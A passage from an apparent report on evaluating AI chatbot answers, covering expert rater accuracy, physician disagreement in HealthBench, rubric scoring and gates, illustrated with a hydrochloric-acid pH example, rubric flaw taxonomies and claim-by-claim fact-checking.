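Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Only 23 of the claims were true, so at least 33 of the specialists' 56 mistakes were planted errors they missed, more than a quarter of all the planted errors. When Huang and colleagues later revealed how they made the test claims, the specialists agreed with 99.3% of the intended answers, so very few of the errors were debatable.

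Experts' 60.8% accuracy was measured on hidden claims that were mostly false, so it doesn't show how accurate they are on ordinary answers. A specialist who rejected every hidden claim would have scored 84%. Among the claims that nobody had altered, only 27% were unsupported, so a rater who tends to believe what they read will do much better on those than on the hidden claims. Checking a research report is also harder than checking a typical chatbot answer, and a single difficult claim could take hours.

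Huang and colleagues then had an AI agent check the same claims. Wherever its answer differed from a specialist's label, the specialist read the agent's evidence and decided whether to change the label. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4% after the first round, then to 85.3% and 90.9% after two more rounds with stronger agents.

The published percentages for the first round can be converted back into counts:

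| Before the challenge | Hidden claims | What the specialist did |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist wrong, agent right | 40 | Corrected 32 |
| Specialist right, agent wrong | 23 | Kept 19, changed 4 to the wrong answer |
| Both right | 64 | Kept all |
| Both wrong | 16 | Corrected none |

The agent alone was right on about 73% of the claims, so the specialists and the agent did better together than either did separately. The specialists were also fairly good at telling a sound objection from a bad one. But some of the improvement may have come from the second reading itself, since some of the original mistakes may have been oversights that any rereading would catch. Huang and colleagues had no comparison group that rechecked its labels without an agent's evidence.

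The first labelling took 65.5% of the specialists' time, and the three follow-up rounds of challenges took 34.5% in total, because each round had fewer disputed claims to settle.

Seeing an AI verdict can also make an expert less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of the most experienced from 82.3% to 45.5%. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. Huang's specialists had already recorded their own verdicts, knew that the agent could be wrong and saw its reasons. This may be why they gave up a correct answer in only 4 of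 23 cases, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

### Where physicians disagree

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health answers, has a much larger set of expert judgments than Krichevsky's or Huang's. Physicians judged whether each answer met written criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgments by 186 physicians. They counted each combination of an answer and a criterion as one case, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. Since 77% of all judgments were "yes", physicians answering at random in that proportion would disagree on about 35%. Kappa is therefore a little under 0.4, which is low for people applying a written criterion.

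To see where the variation in the judgments comes from, Borgohain and Mariathas fitted this model:

judgment = average + physician effect + criterion effect + remainder

Each judgment is scored 1 if the physician said the answer met the criterion and 0 if not. Differences in how lenient physicians are account for 2.4% of the variance in these scores, and differences in how hard the criteria are to meet account for 15.8%. Neither explains the remaining 81.8%.

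Few physicians were consistently strict or lenient, so replacing those who were would do little to reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the share of disputed cases fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

The 81.8% remainder includes differences between the answers themselves, as well as disagreement between physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas assign it to the case and describe it as physicians reacting differently to particular answers, plus random inconsistency, but their model has no separate term for the case. If both physicians agree that one answer clearly meets a criterion and another clearly fails it, the difference between those answers still ends up in the remainder.

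The dispute rate allows a rough estimate of how much of the variance comes from disagreement. If two physicians disagree on about 22% of cases, the variance within cases is about 0.11 out of a total of 0.18, so disagreement about the same answer and criterion would make up about 60% of the variance. The other 40% would reflect differences between criteria and between answers that the physicians agreed on. Disagreement is still the largest part, but the 81.8% figure overstates it.

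Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for features that predict which cases physicians will dispute. The criterion explained only 3.6 to 6.9% of the variation, depending on the method. Medical specialty, the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion helped little or not at all. Physicians did not seem to agree more within their own specialty, but the researchers could have missed a real effect. The dataset doesn't record physicians' specialties, so they had to infer them from the cases each physician had graded.

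Missing information had a clearer effect. In a separate exercise, physicians had classified the questions behind 8,526 of the cases by type of uncertainty.

| Uncertainty in the question | Disputed cases | Odds of a dispute, relative to no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Medical ambiguity made no measurable difference, perhaps because physicians can agree that a good answer should say when the evidence is unsettled. But when a patient asks about a painkiller without mentioning their other illnesses, one physician may accept advice that suits most adults, and another may insist that the chatbot ask about them first. The 95% confidence interval for medical ambiguity runs from 0.82 to 1.25, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

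*ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of Chinese medical answers, compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 matched decisions about whether an answer met a criterion. The hardest cases often involved broadly plausible answers that only implied important details, such as when to seek emergency care or who should not take a drug. The physicians had to decide whether implied advice counted, which a more precise criterion could have specified.

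In the HealthBench analysis, the classification of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disputes. Questions with missing context may also differ from other questions in other ways, such as the criteria physicians applied to them. Only two physicians gave a verdict in 94.1% of cases, so a typical dispute is one against one, with nothing to indicate who was right.

No physician judged the same case twice, so lasting disagreement between physicians can't be separated from each physician's own inconsistency. That inconsistency could be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study by Jackson and colleagues in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had earlier judged to show atypia, a borderline abnormality, and reached the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

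### Choosing raters and settling disputes

Expertise is often narrower than a job title suggests. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues found that specialists in one area of language-model research were slower and made more mistakes when checking a report on a neighbouring area. They also found that senior researchers often paid less attention to fine detail than PhD students did, so they recruited students. These observations are informal, but they suggest choosing raters by their performance on a short test in the exact subject and giving less weight to seniority. Xu and colleagues paid 35 candidates to do a trial and kept 13, partly because others were unwilling to continue.

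Raters also need time. Xu's experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question, although the answers averaged about 100 words. Hosking's crowdworkers had a small fraction of that time. Longer sessions are a poor substitute for more time per answer, because Huang and colleagues saw attention decline as sessions went on.

Experts who have access to sources may not use them. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), a study of how researchers assess answers about scholarly papers, only one of ten experts set out to check the citations. The others found wrong citations by accident. A rating form should therefore ask for a verdict on each important citation. It should also ask the rater to quote any false statement and give a source that contradicts it, as Xu's form did, so that another expert can check the objection quickly.

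Researchers can test whether expert review works by planting errors in chatbot answers. The errors should resemble mistakes that chatbots really make, and raters should see them among ordinary answers. The test also needs unaltered true claims, so that researchers can report missed errors and false alarms separately. Otherwise, a rater who rejected every claim would get a perfect score. If a rater catches 60% of 20 planted errors, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, compared with about 5 for 100 errors. Testing each rater on 100 errors takes a lot of expensive expert time, so it may be more practical to measure a group of raters together than to rank them individually.

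When raters disagree, the simplest solution is a majority vote. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), combining the verdicts of several physicians settled most of the labels. But a vote can discard a real error that only the best-informed rater noticed, which could easily happen with the three Hannover doctors. Discussion can raise agreement without improving accuracy. Huang and colleagues found that this happened because second raters with slightly different expertise often deferred to the first. It is safer for raters to record their verdicts independently and then exchange evidence, with another expert deciding if they still disagree.

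Most disagreements between experts may be minor. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), experts answered questions about the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, and agreed directly on 326 of 500 items. Among the disagreements that went to adjudication, 39.2% involved equivalent answers, 36.4% made no important clinical difference, and 8.4% were clinically significant. In 7.0%, the question or the evidence was ambiguous. Rewriting or dropping such a question is better than forcing a verdict on it.

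Reviewing disputes can correct only errors that at least one rater has noticed. In the first round of Huang's experiment, the specialist and the agent both misjudged 16 of the hidden claims, and the specialists corrected none of them. To find such errors, researchers have to recheck a sample of the answers everyone agreed on.

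## Rubric dimensions and scoring rules that keep accuracy apart from style

A rating form with separate scores for accuracy, completeness and style lets raters record errors directly. This helps only if raters know what to check under each heading and the scoring rule doesn't let good writing make up for a wrong answer. For example, raters might score answers to a short chemistry question: what is the pH of hydrochloric acid at a concentration of 10⁻⁸ moles per litre?

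Answer A is polished and confident. It explains in numbered steps that hydrochloric acid is strong and releases all its hydrogen ions, takes the negative logarithm of 10⁻⁸, and concludes that the pH is 8. Answer B is plain and hedged: "I think it's about 6.98, because most of the hydrogen ions come from the water." B is right. A must be wrong because a pH of 8 is alkaline, and adding acid to neutral water can't make it alkaline.

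A's formula ignores the hydrogen ions that water itself supplies. The positive charges in the solution must balance the negative ones, so the concentration of hydrogen ions, x, equals that of chloride (10⁻⁸) plus that of hydroxide. At 25°C, the concentrations of hydrogen and hydroxide ions always multiply to 10⁻¹⁴, which makes the hydroxide concentration 10⁻¹⁴/x:

x = 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻¹⁴/x

x² − 10⁻⁸x − 10⁻¹⁴ = 0

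x = (10⁻⁸ + √(10⁻¹⁶ + 4 × 10⁻¹⁴)) / 2 ≈ 1.051 × 10⁻⁷

pH = −log₁₀(1.051 × 10⁻⁷) ≈ 6.98

### Dimensions of substance

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* sorts mistakes into 20 patterns in seven categories: incorrect answers, invented content, omissions, misread questions, failures to combine sources, formatting problems and system failures. The researchers built it from 68 answers to questions that two scientists wrote about their own papers. Ten other scientists then tested it on answers about their own papers. The answers came from Mixtral 8x7B, an old and fairly small model. The error rates are therefore out of date, but the categories are still useful.

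A rater checks the main conclusion against a reference answer or an independent calculation, which exposes A's error at once. The rater also has to check that the conclusion answers the question. One of the ten scientists asked how diffractive optics (components that steer light with fine patterns) are made, and got a description of their properties and uses instead. Most of it was true, so a rater who checked only the individual facts would have passed an answer that didn't address the question.

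Graders need to check supporting statements separately, because a correct conclusion can make a false statement beside it look credible. *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an answer about how electrons pair up in cuprates, a family of copper-based superconductors. The answer correctly says that the evidence favours a pattern called d-wave. But it also presents neutron scattering as evidence about the pairing pattern, which that technique doesn't measure, and none of its references mention neutron scattering.

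To score completeness, a rater lists what a correct answer needs and checks for each item. In the pH question, the essential item is the contribution of water. The expert schema separates incompleteness from incorrectness because an answer can be accurate but incomplete, or can cover every part of the question and get some of it wrong. One answer correctly listed four measurements that engineers had made on a set of microphones, but the experts considered it misleading because it left out details such as the calibration frequency and sound level. Readers can often fill in an omission by asking a follow-up question, but they have no reason to ask one when they believe a false statement.

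Checking the reasoning catches right answers reached by a wrong method. Suppose a third chatbot adds the acid's 10⁻⁸ to the 10⁻⁷ found in pure water and gets a pH of 6.96. This is close, but the method is wrong because adding acid reduces the hydrogen ions that water supplies. At an acid concentration of 10⁻⁷, the same shortcut gives 6.70 when the right value is 6.79. The reasoning check also covers contradictions between steps, such as when an answer tries several formulas before settling on the correct one.

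To score support from sources, the rater opens each important citation and checks that the source exists, is reliable and says what the answer claims. This catches invented references, such as one the schema's developers found to page 13 of a ten-page article. It also catches real sources that don't apply. For example, A could cite a real textbook for its formula, but the formula works only when the acid supplies far more hydrogen ions than the water does.

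Calibration is harder to score, because it can only be measured over many answers. *ExecRubrics* (2026), a proposal for turning rubrics into computer programs, gives "does not overstate certainty" as an example of a criterion too vague to apply without further judgement. A simpler method is for the rater to record how sure each answer sounds and compare that with its correctness later. A would count as a wrong answer that sounds certain, and B as a right answer that sounds hesitant. If B's chatbot hedged equally on everything, its hedges would not help readers tell which of its answers were right.

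Severity of harm is how much damage an error could do if the reader acted on it. It depends on how the answer is used as well as on the error. A student who relied on an incorrect pH of 8 would lose a mark, but a technician who relied on it could ruin an experiment, so the rater needs to know who is asking and why. The rater should also judge severity separately from how obvious the mistake is.

### Dimensions of style

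Clarity is whether the intended reader can follow the answer. Undefined terms and vague references make an answer less clear. Some clarity problems are also factual errors. The expert schema lists wrong mathematical symbols under formatting, but in one answer they made an equation incorrect. A rater should mark such an error under accuracy as well.

Structure is whether the order and layout help the reader find and connect the main points. Headings and bullet points are poor evidence of this. An answer can look well organised while discussing four papers one after another and never making the requested comparison, which is a failure to combine sources under the schema. Tone is whether the manner suits the reader, for example whether a reply to a frightened patient is considerate. The instructions should exclude certainty from the tone score, or a confident answer will earn credit for its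 certainty under both tone and calibration.

A computer can measure length, so the rater only has to judge whether an answer contains material the reader doesn't need. People seem to notice such material readily. Before seeing a checklist, eight of the ten scientists who tested the schema complained about wordiness, while only one noticed invented citation details. With the checklist, eight found them according to the paper's table, though the paper's text names only five. Some of the gain may come from their seeing the answers a second time.

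### Expert scores for answers on superconductivity

Guo's study shows how much the choice of dimensions matters. Twelve specialists in cuprate superconductors wrote 67 questions, which the researchers put to six systems in December 2024. ChatGPT, Perplexity, Claude and Gemini searched the web. The other two, NotebookLM (a Google product that answers from documents the user supplies) and a system the researchers built, worked from 1,726 selected experimental papers.

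Nine experts, who didn't know which system had written which answer, graded subsets of the answers as bad (0), acceptable (1) or good (2) on four dimensions:

| Dimension | What the expert checked |
|---|---|
| Balanced perspective | Whether the answer presents competing views where the field disagrees |
| Factual comprehensiveness | Whether it includes the known experimental facts |
| Succinctness | Whether it is brief and clear, without rambling |
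| Support by evidence | Whether it rests on trustworthy experiments and cites them properly |

NotebookLM scored significantly higher than all four web-searching systems on comprehensiveness, balance and evidence. Its lead on succinctness was small, and it was not significant against Gemini. A single overall score would have hidden this difference. Two experts also graded the relevance of images from the two systems that regularly supplied them. The researchers' own system scored higher than Perplexity, which often showed sketches from non-scientific websites.

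Guo and colleagues credit the curated papers for the better answers. The evidence for this is weaker than they suggest in their summary, because their own system used the same papers and did not differ significantly from any of the web-searching systems on comprehensiveness. They also told NotebookLM to summarise the major points of view, which is almost exactly what earns a high score on the first dimension. They describe no such instruction for the web-searching systems.

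None of the four dimensions measures only whether the statements are true. An expert who spotted the false claim about neutron scattering could lower the evidence score or mention the claim in a comment, but an answer with a false claim could get the same evidence score as one with thin citations. In their comments, the experts reported false or outdated claims and a generally authoritative tone that could mislead non-experts. A separate score for false statements would have let readers compare the systems on accuracy.

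With a three-point scale, each expert must also decide how many missing facts make an answer merely acceptable. For a question about quantum critical points (transitions at absolute zero), the panel listed ten kinds of evidence that a full answer should mention, and the best answers included only a few. Question-specific rubrics score answers against a list like this.

### Criteria written for each question

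HealthBench applies this idea on a large scale. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public reimplementation of OpenAI's test, 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to develop it, and its 5,000 conversations have more than 48,000 criteria between them. Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. A language model reads the answer and decides, for one criterion at a time, whether the answer meets it. The score for a conversation is then:

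score = points earned, including deductions / sum of all positive points available

*OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces some of the criteria for a question about neck pain from leaning over a phone. An answer earns 9 points for direct advice on relieving the strain and improving posture, and 6 for suggesting less texting and more calls. It loses 5 for not advising the user to seek help if headaches, tingling or weakness get worse. A negative criterion can therefore penalise an omission as well as a false statement. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that a single conversation can have a negative score, every conversation counts equally in the average, and only the average is limited to the range from 0 to 1.

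Deductions alone don't guarantee that an accurate answer beats an inaccurate one. Inspect Evals illustrates the method with a diabetic patient who is afraid of starting insulin. An answer can earn 5 points for explaining why doctors prescribe insulin, 7 for safety monitoring, 6 for addressing the fear of needles and 4 for advising the patient to consult a professional about the dose. It loses 8 for inventing clinical information. An answer that earns all 22 points but includes invented information scores (22 − 8)/22, or 64%. An answer with no invented information that covers only the reasons for insulin and the monitoring scores 12/22, or 55%.

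Completeness strongly influences HealthBench scores. It accounts for 39% of the criteria, compared with 33% for accuracy, 16% for awareness of context, 8% for communication quality and 4% for following instructions. In OpenAI's original tests, physicians working without AI scored 13%, probably because they wrote less than the criteria required. The score can't mean that 87% of what they wrote was wrong.

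The score for each dimension is therefore more informative than the total. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compares a medical language model with the general model its developers started from. On the 1,000 hardest HealthBench conversations, training raised the total by 19 points. Completeness rose by 24 points and awareness of context by 27, but accuracy rose by only 9, and communication quality fell by 3.

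Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues at OpenAI released a successor, HealthBench Professional, in 2026. It uses real requests from clinicians for help with consultations, writing and research. Some of the clinicians deliberately try to make the model fail. The test also adjusts scores for length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. *InclusionMed* (2026), which used the test alongside four others, notes that it adjusts each answer's score before averaging.

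KMed-31B's developers saw how much this adjustment can matter when they trained a model with two kinds of automated grading. In one, the grader checked each criterion separately and added up the points. In the other, it read the whole rubric and gave a single score.

| Scoring method used in training | HealthBench Hard, unadjusted | HealthBench Hard, adjusted | Professional, unadjusted | Professional, adjusted |
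|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each criterion separately | 56.2 | 3.8 | 68.3 | 44.6 |
| One score for the whole rubric | 50.5 | 31.9 | 64.1 | 53.5 |

Scoring each criterion separately produced final answers about twice as long. They met more of the criteria and won on the unadjusted scores, but lost badly after the adjustment. *KMed-31B Technical Report* suggests that a grader giving one overall score stops rewarding additions to an answer once they no longer change its general impression, while summing the separate scores rewards every addition. The developers ran most configurations only once, but differences this large are unlikely to be noise.

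A length adjustment treats padding and necessary detail alike, and it doesn't penalize false statements in an answer of normal length. It also makes results harder to compare across reports. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives HealthBench Professional scores of 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians and 43.7 for physicians' answers. OpenAI built both the product and the test, so it would help to know how each dimension contributed to the gap.

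### Specific against generic rubrics

Writing criteria for every question takes a lot of expert time, so it matters whether a generic rubric would work as well. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) compared four ways of grading HealthBench answers: with no rubric, with five general criteria such as accuracy and completeness, with 37 more detailed criteria that many questions share, and with the physicians' criteria for the specific question. The graders were Qwen language models of several sizes, and each had to score a good answer above a bad one.

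The question-specific criteria gave the highest accuracy, followed by the 37 shared criteria and then no rubric. Graders often decided that both answers met the coarser shared criteria, which produced many ties. In the pH example, a grader could accept that both answers "use appropriate chemistry", but only B meets the criterion "takes account of the hydrogen ions from water". A specific criterion also gives a grader some of the knowledge needed to apply it.

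The test was easier than most real comparisons. Physicians wrote the good answers, while a model wrote the bad ones to satisfy criteria from other, randomly chosen questions. Many of the bad answers were probably off topic, which is the flaw a question-specific rubric detects best. The experiment is good evidence that specific criteria help graders recognise a relevant answer, but weaker evidence that they help graders find one false sentence in such an answer.

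Dhole and Agichtein also tested whether a language model could write the criteria. They scored physicians' answers with the model's criteria and with the physicians' own criteria. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.43 when the model worked from instructions alone, and at 0.55 when it also saw physicians' criteria for similar questions (1 would mean identical rankings). But these examples also led the model to repeat itself. In a case about a woman in labour at a rural clinic, its criteria rewarded advice to transfer her to a hospital and separately penalised omitting it, so the same point counted twice.

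### Adding up the scores

Even with well-chosen dimensions, the way a rubric combines them can hide a serious error. Suppose a chemist scores the two pH answers from 1 to 5 on five dimensions:

| Dimension | Answer A (pH 8) | Answer B (pH 6.98) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 5 |
| Completeness | 4 | 4 |
| Clarity | 5 | 3 |
| Structure | 5 | 3 |
| Tone | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 20 | 18 |

A wins even though the chemist gave it the lowest possible mark for accuracy. Three of the five dimensions concern style, and A's six-point lead on those outweighs its four-point deficit on accuracy. The 4 for completeness is also generous, since A left out the water. A stricter chemist would give A a 1 for completeness, and B would win by 18 to 17. The halo effect, in which a good impression raises unrelated scores, could easily decide a comparison this close.

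One remedy is to give accuracy more weight. If it counts double, B wins by 23 to 21. But any fixed weight can fail when two answers differ little in accuracy and a lot in style. If one answer scores 5 for accuracy and the other 3, the less accurate answer can still lead by up to 12 points across clarity, structure and tone. Accuracy would then have to count more than six times as much as each of the others to guarantee that the more accurate answer wins. With a weight that high, trivial slips would also decide comparisons between two good answers.

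A gate avoids this by treating critical errors differently from minor ones. If a critical error limits an answer to 40% of the available points, A's total falls from 20 to 10, and B wins by 18 to 10. Under a stricter rule, A gets zero. Under both rules, style still helps decide between answers without critical errors.

*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) uses the strict version on 223 professional tasks, such as assessing an offer to buy a company. An answer that fails any mandatory criterion scores zero. The best of 16 models passed on 27.9% of the tasks. Answers that scored zero still met about half of the other criteria, so a simple sum would have given substantial credit to well-presented work on the wrong problem. The models that passed had similar quality scores, averaging about 83%, so most of the difference between models came from how often they met the mandatory criteria.

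A gate can also apply within a single dimension. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health assistants for patients, certain failures force the lowest score of 1 on the relevant dimension, and an answer needs at least 3 to pass that dimension. This stops good performance on other aspects of safety from offsetting a serious safety error. If someone then added up the dimensions, A would still beat B, because A's accuracy score is already 1 and the gate can't lower it.

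### When the error flag is wrong

With a gate, the result depends heavily on who decides which errors are critical. Suppose the person who wrote the answer key for the pH question used the textbook formula and got 8. An automated check based on that key will flag B and pass A. If the chemist's scores stay the same, A keeps its 20 points and B drops from 18 to 10, or to 0 under the strict rule. The simple sum also ranks the wrong answer first, but by only two points.

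False flags are a particular problem when critical errors are rare. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 answers contain a critical error, and that a rater catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the sound answers. The rater will correctly flag 18 answers and wrongly flag 49, so nearly three-quarters of the penalized answers will be sound. False flags mostly add noise if they are spread evenly across chatbots, but they can change the ranking if they fall more often on a chatbot that gives correct but unusual answers.

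Requiring two out of three raters to agree helps a great deal if they make their mistakes independently. In the same example, it would produce about 19 correct flags and 7 false ones. But raters who learned the same misleading formula don't make independent mistakes, so another expert should check the evidence for a flag before it affects the score.

Strict gates with several mandatory criteria can also give sound answers a score of zero. If a gate has four criteria, and raters independently make the mistake of failing a sound answer on each one 5% of the time, about 19% of sound answers will score zero. This is a reason to keep the list of critical errors short and to publish the scores both with and without the gate.

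### Agreement about critical errors

*Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues, 2026) used a gate to test 22 models on inertial confinement fusion, in which lasers or other drivers compress a small capsule of fuel until its atoms fuse. Fusion researchers wrote 250 questions with reference answers. Three automated graders (GPT-5.4, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Nemotron Ultra) scored three attempts at each question, with the model's identity hidden.

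For a numerical question, the value counted for 55% of the score, the method for 20%, the units for 15%, and assumptions and uncertainty for 10%. Clarity, structure and tone earned no points. Answer A to the pH question could earn at most 45%, and only if a grader fully accepted its faulty method. A critical error, such as an incorrect equation, limited the score to 40% even if the final number was right. An answer with a correct value but an invalid or contradictory derivation could earn up to 70%. Radha and colleagues used the median of the three graders' scores and required at least two graders to agree on a critical error.

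Pairs of graders agreed on 82.0 to 87.8% of the critical-error flags, but on only 59.8 to 76.0% of the rubric points. Two graders are more likely to agree on a flag by luck, because a flag has only two possible values and a score has many. Disagreement about a flag also tends to cause disagreement about points, since one grader will limit the score to 40% and the other won't. The gap therefore doesn't show that serious errors are easier to agree on than finer differences in quality.

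Chance produces even more agreement when flags are rare, which is also why the two eye specialists agreed so often about the dogs. Two graders who each flag a random 10% of the answers will agree on 82% of them (1% that both flag and 81% that neither does), the same as the lowest figure in the fusion study.

In the fusion study, graders flagged critical errors in 58 to 71% of answers to numerical questions, depending on the model. These questions made up about a quarter of the test, so graders flagged at least about 15% of all answers. At that rate, the agreement figures would correspond to a kappa of only about 0.3 to 0.5. If graders flagged half of all answers, which is also plausible, kappa would be about 0.64 to 0.76. Agreement was clearly better than chance, but how much better depends on the overall flag rate.

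Radha and colleagues describe a case in which Mistral missed a critical error and gave an answer 100%, while the other two graders gave it 40%. Taking the middle score corrected the mistake. The scientists also checked 30 judgements, covering ten questions and all three graders, and agreed with every one. Finding no mistakes in 30 independent checks would still be compatible with an error rate of about 10%, and these checks were not fully independent because the graders judged the same ten questions.

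## What rubrics miss, and checking answers claim by claim

A rubric covers only what its author thought to include, so an answer loses no marks for a false statement that no criterion addresses. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places the city in Asia. The answer got full marks because the rubric, which a language model had written, checked only the name of the capital.

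A criterion can also cover the right point too vaguely. In another of their examples, the rubric required a definition of convergence without specifying what it had to contain, so an answer passed even though it described the concept incorrectly. For a sequence of numbers, a precise criterion would require the answer to explain that, for any positive distance, the terms eventually stay within that distance of the limit.

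The researchers' method, RubricArmor, looks for such gaps before anyone uses the rubric. A language model writes an answer designed to meet every criterion while failing the task. If further checks confirm that the answer passes and is seriously flawed, the model revises the rubric to catch the flaw. The cycle repeats for up to seven rounds.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Across nine test sets, the revised rubrics scored the better answer higher 77.1% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one step. On knowledge questions, the figure rose from 62.0% to 74.0%. Some of the remaining failures may come from GPT-4.1 mini, the grader that applied the criteria. The method is also limited to preparing a rubric for mistakes that the attacking model generates.

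### Common flaws in rubrics

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents RIFT, a taxonomy of the ways a rubric can fail. Experts wrote critiques of real rubrics, GPT-5.2 grouped the first critiques into candidate flaws, and the experts revised the list over several rounds, covering 85 rubrics in total. The current version lists nine flaws. It drops low-signal criteria, one of the eight flaws in an earlier version.

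The table shows how the seven flaws most relevant to accuracy apply to the earlier pH question, where the polished Answer A wrongly gave 8 and the plain Answer B correctly gave 6.98.

| Flaw | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | "The explanation is convincing" | A's confident steps may earn the points |
| Bundled | "Gives the right pH, shows the calculation and states the temperature", all or nothing | B gets zero, like A, if it leaves out the temperature |
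| Ungrounded | "The pH is correct", with no value supplied | A grader who trusts the textbook formula passes A |
| Missing | No criterion about the hydrogen ions from water | A loses nothing for ignoring them |
| Hackable | "Shows at least five steps" | A can earn the points by padding |
| Low-signal | "The answer discusses pH" | Both answers pass |
| Redundant | "Well organised" and "clearly structured" as separate criteria | A's layout earns points twice |

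RIFT also covers criteria that assess the wrong thing (misaligned) or demand more than the question does (rigid), and badly chosen weights. Aich and colleagues report that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to less essential criteria. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because the "expert panel" that decided what was essential was five GPT-5.5 personas. In a short rubric, the correlation between weight and importance can also fall below zero by chance.

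### An audit of medical rubrics

In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) used the earlier version of RIFT to audit three medical tests. On HealthBench Professional, which has 1,135 physician-written criteria for 525 conversations, they had five language models look for the flaws, with GPT-5.4 as the main detector.

| Flaw | Flagged by GPT-5.4 | Flagged by at least three of five models |
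|---|---|---|
| Misaligned or rigid | 65.4% of criteria | 55.9% |
| Subjective | 40.7% of criteria | 16.4% |
| Bundled | 29.6% of criteria | 11.3% |
| Ungrounded | 23.3% of criteria | 20.6% |
| Missing criteria | 97.7% of conversations | 89.1% |

The rates for the other flaws depended heavily on the model. They ranged from 12.4% to 89.7% of conversations for low-signal criteria and from 1.6% to 41.9% for hackable rubrics. On the separate MentalHealthBench, a single model found redundant criteria in 8.8% of conversations.

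These figures are rough at best. The five models barely agreed on which criteria were flawed (kappa 0.08 to 0.30), and no physician checked their verdicts. Aich and colleagues tested another model, Claude Opus 4.8, on a mix of sound rubrics and rubrics with planted flaws. It correctly identified only 18% of the sound ones, and two-thirds of its "misaligned" verdicts were wrong. The high rate of missing criteria is easier to believe, because HealthBench Professional averages only about two criteria per conversation and most of its rubrics probably leave something out.

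To measure how bundling affects scores, Dixit and Hosseini split each bundled criterion into equal parts and regraded the same answers. Suppose a criterion gives 8 points for mentioning at least one of four warning signs. An answer that mentions only one gets 8 points before the split and 2 after. If the criterion instead requires all four signs, an answer that mentions three gets 0 points before the split and 6 after.

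The scores moved in the predicted directions. In the affected conversations, splitting "at least one" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 percentage points, and splitting "all" criteria raised them by about 19. Across the whole test, splitting both kinds lowered six models' scores by 0.6 to 2.9 points and left their ranking unchanged. Most scores on MentalHealthBench rose slightly because over half of its "at least one" criteria were penalties.

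A changed score doesn't prove that the original criterion was wrong. For example, if any one of four drugs is a suitable treatment, an answer that names one deserves full marks. Dixit and Hosseini also tested only bundling this way. Missing and ungrounded criteria are more likely to leave false statements unpenalized and could affect the ranking more.

### Checking each claim

A rubric author could try to close the gap by adding a criterion that every statement must be true. Under RIFT, that criterion would be ungrounded unless the rubric also specified which statements to check, which sources to use and how to settle conflicts. Claim-by-claim checking provides such a procedure, and it starts from the statements in the answer, so nobody has to predict the errors.

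Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, followed this procedure with human checkers to create a test for automated ones. They collected 170 chatbot answers to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media. A language model first split each answer into single claims that make sense on their own, which means replacing pronouns with what they refer to and adding details that the original sentence only implied. For example, "It is therefore 8" would become "The pH of hydrochloric acid at 10⁻⁸ moles per litre is 8."

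The researchers next discarded opinions and other statements that can't be true or false, which made up 9.1% of the 1,913 claims. For each remaining claim, they searched the web and kept up to ten pages from a fixed list of accountable sources, such as government departments and newspapers. They excluded two fact-checking sites, which might already have published a verdict on the claim. They also recorded the date, because the answers to 46% of the questions can change over time.

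Three people then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. One chatbot had written that there is normally a fee for calling an ambulance in Japan, which the evidence refuted because the service is free. Checkers also need a clear rule for partial evidence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) instructs its automated checker to label a claim "supported" only when the evidence covers all of it, and not to treat a figure for one year as enough on its own to refute a claim about another.

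The last step combines the labels into a score, which depends heavily on how unresolved claims are treated. Niwa and colleagues found 929 supported claims, 250 refuted claims and 559 without enough information. The share of supported claims is 53% if unresolved claims are included in the total and 79% if they are left out. This choice can also change a comparison between two chatbots, because one that writes about obscure subjects will have more unresolved claims.

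### Precision, recall and the target number

The share of claims that are supported is called precision. A chatbot can raise its precision by writing very little, so many methods also compare the number of supported claims with a target number, K. *FactCorrector* (2026) gives the formulas, where T is the number of claims and S the number supported:

precision = S / T

recall = S / K, or 1 if S is greater than K

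combined score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

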